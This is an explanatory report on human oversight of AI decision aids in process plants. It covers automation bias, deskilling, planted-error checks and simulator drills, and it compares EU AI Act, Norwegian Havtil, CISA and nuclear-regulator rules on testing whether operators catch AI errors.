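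Two reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they do different work. In a hazard study, one engineer could compare the AI's draft with the plant drawings while another lists hazards without seeing the draft. This takes more staff time than a second signature because the second engineer has to repeat part of the analysis. Using an AI for the second search would take less staff time, but Everett and colleagues' results suggest that it should not see the engineer's list first.

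### Manual operation and drills

Regular practice without the tool is meant to limit deskilling and should also make checks more effective. In Frank and Kluge's experiment, a half-hour refresher reduced students' loss of skill, but the task was a start-up sequence and did not involve an AI tool.

Operators can most safely run a live plant manually when nothing is wrong, but they then learn the least about emergencies. They also lose the tool's help, and in Skitka's 1999 experiment the help from an automated aid outweighed the errors it caused. A simulator is therefore a better place to practise abnormal events.

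In the drills that Bridges and colleagues describe, the operator is told which alarm to respond to. A drill for AI errors could not do this, because the operator would have to work out that something was wrong. The operator might see a normal screen, a reassuring message from the aid and two flow meters that disagree.

Document reviewers need practice too. Stein recommends periodic manual review exercises, in which staff assess safety evidence without AI. A company could also use these exercises to test the tool, by comparing the problems these staff find with those found by colleagues using it.

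### Planted errors

People stop checking mainly because they almost never find anything, and planted errors give them something to find. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

In the earlier example, the tool is wrong once in 1,000 uses and the engineer finds half of its errors. Without planted errors, 78 per cent of engineers who check 500 outputs would find no errors. If the company plants an error in one output in 50, each engineer will receive ten planted errors over the same 500 outputs, and only about one engineer in 1,000 will find none of them.

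Estimating the detection rate d from planted errors takes a fairly large sample. If an engineer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To show that a team catches at least nine in ten errors, the company would need to plant 29 and the team would have to find them all.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all wrong numbers, reviewers may learn to look for wrong numbers and still overlook missing hazards.

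This measure can also introduce errors. In the example, reviewers miss one real error in every 2,000 outputs and one planted error in every 100. If the company then fails to remove one in 20 of the planted errors that reviewers missed, as many planted errors as real ones will get through. The company needs to keep a register of every planted error and have someone with the register do a final check before anyone uses the document.

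### A control-room aid and a hazard-study assistant

The most useful changes to the propane diagnosis aid are to its screen. The screen could show each diagnosis beside the two flow readings and list the readings that would prove it wrong. It could also display a specific warning during start-ups and other conditions missing from the aid's training data.

In a slow upset, the operator could enter a diagnosis before seeing the aid's. If propane is leaking at three tonnes an hour, a 30-second delay releases another 25 kilograms, which may be acceptable if it leads to a better decision. In an alarm flood or a fast reaction, the operator should see the advice immediately.

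None of these changes helps if the aid misses a leak, so the operator also needs to compare the two meters on a schedule. Writing down both readings and their difference is better than ticking a box, because someone who only glances at a reading may see what they expect to see. Operators should practise catching missed leaks and wrong diagnoses in a simulator, because giving them false advice on purpose in a live control room could cause an accident.

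The hazard-study assistant allows more time for independent work. The team could finish each section of the petrol tank study before opening the AI's version, an arrangement that scored well in Siddique's model. The AI would prepare its version without seeing the team's.

Every safeguard in the AI's worksheet could link to the instrument drawing, so that a reviewer can quickly see whether an alarm and a gauge share a sensor. The assistant could also list the assumptions behind each row. The row for "more flow" might assume that the valve to the other tank stays open, and seeing that assumption would lead the team to the hazard missing from the draft. Ghosh and colleagues' results are too weak to show that these measures will work, but the company could test them by planting errors and omissions in the drafts.

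Transparent displays have the best evidence from plant staff, because Skraaning and Jamieson tested them with licensed nuclear crews. Plant operators also took part in the drills that Bridges and colleagues describe, but those drills didn't involve an AI tool or compare the operators with a group that had not practised. The experiments on failure training and refresher practice used engineering students, and those on accountability and working in pairs also used students. The tests of explanations, confidence ratings and forcing functions used medical staff or online participants. The case for having hazard-study teams work before they see the AI's draft is still based on numbers that Siddique assumed.

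## Legal and regulatory requirements for human oversight

Companies can mostly choose which of these measures to adopt. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will make some of them compulsory, but only for systems that count as high-risk under the Act.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rules on human oversight as they stood in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the AI Act calls automation bias.

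Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, but they remain free to organise their own resources for oversight, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

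*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, competing tasks are one of the better-supported causes of complacency, but the provider of a diagnosis aid doesn't decide how many other units the operator has to watch.

Being aware of automation bias also does little to prevent it, as Skitka's 1999 experiment showed. A provider could warn every user about it without changing their behaviour much.

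Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how to test whether people catch errors or what share they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with requirements like this. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but testing whether an operator would press it in time requires a realistic failure, an operator who isn't expecting one, and enough trials to tell skill from luck.

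The Act is stricter about AI systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 14 does not require this second confirmation for a tool that advises on opening a gas valve.

### When an industrial tool counts as high-risk

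The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this category to tools that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and are used by an organisation that a member state has formally designated as critical. Two gas plants could therefore run the same software under different rules if only one has been designated as critical.

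The gas category covers production, storage, refining and treatment, but the draft leaves out the oil sector, including oil refineries and storage. It also leaves out AI in nuclear energy production, apart from some electrical parts of the plant. Chemical manufacture is not on the list. An AI tool that supervises the filling of a petrol tank would therefore fall outside this category even if its failure could cause an accident like Buncefield. The terminal would still have to comply with the Seveso III Directive, the EU's law on major accident hazards, but it has no rules specific to AI.

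For an operator's decision aid, the draft is hard to apply. It states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a provider cannot escape the rules just by adding a person. Yet several of its examples seem to depend on exactly that:

- A tool that detects anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, is high-risk.
- A tool that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not, because it only enriches the operator's decision.
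- A tool that warns a control centre of a coming outage is not, partly because it takes no action itself.

The draft correctly adds that a false alarm from the outage tool does not cause an outage, but it does not discuss what happens if the tool misses a real problem and the operator takes the lack of a warning as reassurance. This is an omission error, the kind of error a warning tool is most likely to cause.

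A better argument for excluding some tools is that a backup system could prevent the harm if they fail. Under the draft, providers should consider this, and a maintenance tool for gas pipelines is excluded because the existing safety systems keep working independently. This fits the principle of protection layers, provided that someone has shown the backup to be independent. The post-Buncefield review by Chambers and colleagues found that many companies had not shown this.

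The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, after the Commission had published the draft in May. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience are now excluded from the category of safety components, but a system belongs in it if its failure would endanger health and safety. A diagnosis aid that could let a gas leak grow by failing to flag it might therefore count as a safety component, even if the seller describes it as an efficiency tool. This will depend on whether authorities accept that a tool can endanger people through the operator who relies on it.

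### Later dates and old designs

The July regulation also delayed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment, apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery will come under its own sector law, which must provide a consistent level of protection by the same date.

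Many tools will stay outside the rules for longer. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. The exemption covers the whole type and model, including units sold later. If a supplier sells the first copy of a control-room aid in November 2027, a gas plant could buy the same design in 2030 without the Article 14 requirements applying.

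The regulation also weakened the AI literacy duty, which applies to every AI system, including an engineer's chatbot. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Norway applies its existing barrier rules

The Norwegian regulator Havtil took a different approach in its 2025 letter to the petroleum industry. Its regulations set goals without prescribing a technology, so it considers them equally applicable to AI. In the letter, Havtil explains what each regulation means for a company that uses AI. It also considers the evidence on AI in safety-related systems so limited that the precautionary principle should apply.

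Where AI forms part of a barrier, the usual requirements for reliability, robustness and independence apply, including those for independence in fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems. A company therefore cannot relax them just because a new component performs well on average.

The rules on qualifying new technology come closest to requiring proof that oversight works. Havtil expects test criteria to cover failures, hazards and accidents as well as normal operation. They must also cover how people, the AI and the organisation perform together. For the propane diagnosis aid, the company would have to test operators using the aid and could not rely on a vendor's accuracy figure alone. The accident cases should include a leak that the aid misses.

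However, the letter sets no pass mark, so a company could test three operators on one obvious fault and argue that it had met the requirement. Havtil would have to judge whether the test was representative, and its staff would need to know enough about automation bias to ask for harder cases.

Other parts of the letter deal with problems that investigators would face after an accident. Companies must document how they developed and use an AI system, including its data, training and validation, and make the documents available for audits and investigations. They must also monitor the system's performance throughout its life. Good records of each version give investigators a better chance of reconstructing the advice an operator received.

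### International advice on operator dependence

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describe the loss of human skill more directly than Article 14 or Havtil's letter. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote them with its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The principles are voluntary.

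CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. They recommend that companies maintain those skills and teach staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. This is good advice because such evidence does not depend on the AI.

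The principles are less convincing about the benefits of keeping a person in the loop. They list maintaining human training as one benefit, but Bainbridge's argument and Kluge's work on simulated plants give reason to doubt that oversight does this.

CISA and its partners also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and procedures for bypassing a failed tool. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, but don't explain whether this includes recommending decisions to a busy operator.

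Their worked example, an assessment of an AI tool meant to detect generator failures 30 days in advance, has a gap similar to the Commission's. The only risk it lists is that wrong predictions could lead the company to replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the tool could miss a failing generator after technicians have stopped looking for the signs themselves.

### Nuclear power and the missing failure rate

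In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Without that probability, the usual calculation of accident risk is incomplete.

The cautious approach is to give the AI component no credit for reducing risk. Suppose a dangerous state arises once in ten years and the plant must limit accidents to one in 10,000 years. The other barriers must then keep 999 of every 1,000 such states from becoming accidents. If the operator stops nine in ten, an automatic system independent of both the AI and the operator must stop 99 in 100 of the rest.

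The operator would have to achieve that rate when the AI gives wrong output or no output. Researchers can measure the operator's rate under these conditions in a simulator, even if nobody can calculate how often the AI will fail in service.

General standards offer only partial help. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It classifies AI partly by its role and notes that AI outside a safety function can still affect that function indirectly. An advisory tool could do this by changing how an operator responds to an alarm. But companies cannot certify against a technical report, because it contains guidance rather than requirements. CISA and its partners found in 2025 that international AI standards were still mostly suited to office computing rather than plant equipment.

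Britain's HSE relies on general law, as Havtil does. Under its published approach, companies must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's older criteria for fuel storage are more specific about people, and an inspector could reasonably apply them to an operator whom a company counts as a safeguard against AI errors.

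### What companies would have to show

The three instruments with the most detailed provisions on oversight differ as follows.

| Question | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Havtil's 2025 letter | CISA and partners (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company test whether oversight works? | Oversight must be effective, but Article 14 sets no test | Yes, tests must cover people and AI together, with no pass mark | Recommends testing the AI and teaching staff to validate its output |
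| Must staff keep the skill to work without the tool? | Articles 14 and 26 do not require it | Requires training and drills, but does not mention unaided work | Recommends it |
| Must anyone report AI incidents? | Providers must report serious incidents | The letter lists no AI-specific duty | Recommends that vendors disclose signs of improper advice |
| Does it cover engineers' office use? | Mostly not, apart from AI literacy | Yes, where it affects safety | Only briefly |

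For major hazards, the EU's duty to report serious AI incidents is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists the outcomes that count as serious, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an operator catches wrong AI advice in time, none of these outcomes occurs, so the error would normally go unreported.

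Paragraph 9 of *Article 73* narrows the duty further for providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent EU reporting duties. They need to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An explosion could then appear in another authority's records, where staff may have no reason to ask about AI.

The EU and Norwegian rules differ most on office use. An AI assistant that drafts a hazard study would probably not be high-risk under the Commission's draft, because it provides information and does not directly protect a plant. Norway's rules on analyses and decisions do cover it. They require companies to make the model's purpose and the limits of its data visible, and to involve the relevant specialists and users.

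### General rules or rules for AI

The main argument for technology-neutral rules is that they apply wherever there is a hazard. A petrol tank can explode whether or not Annex III lists its sector, and a tool's legal status shouldn't depend on how its seller describes it. Such rules also apply immediately. Havtil could use its existing regulations in 2025, while the EU had to postpone its high-risk requirements because the standards were late.

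Supporters of specific rules can reply that AI fails in ways that older regulations did not anticipate. The European Union justifies its requirements by citing risks including unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency. General duties also work only if companies know how to apply them. Havtil often meets decision-makers who know little about how AI is regulated. Its auditors had also heard for years that the operator was the safeguard, although the barrier rules already applied. This is evidence that the general duty needed explaining, and perhaps a more definite test.

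A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping the general rule that every barrier must be effective and independent, and adding one requirement for AI. A company that counts a person as protection against a tool's errors would have to measure how many of those errors the person catches. The test would take place under a normal workload and include hazards the tool misses as well as wrong advice it gives. Demonstrating a nine-in-ten detection rate requires 29 planted errors, which six operators could cover in five simulator sessions each, with one error per session.

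The main objection is that operators who know about the test will be more alert than on an ordinary night shift, so the result would overstate their usual performance. If a team fails even under those conditions, the company has good grounds to stop counting that team as a safety barrier. If the team passes, the regulator would still need records from normal work to know whether that performance lasts.
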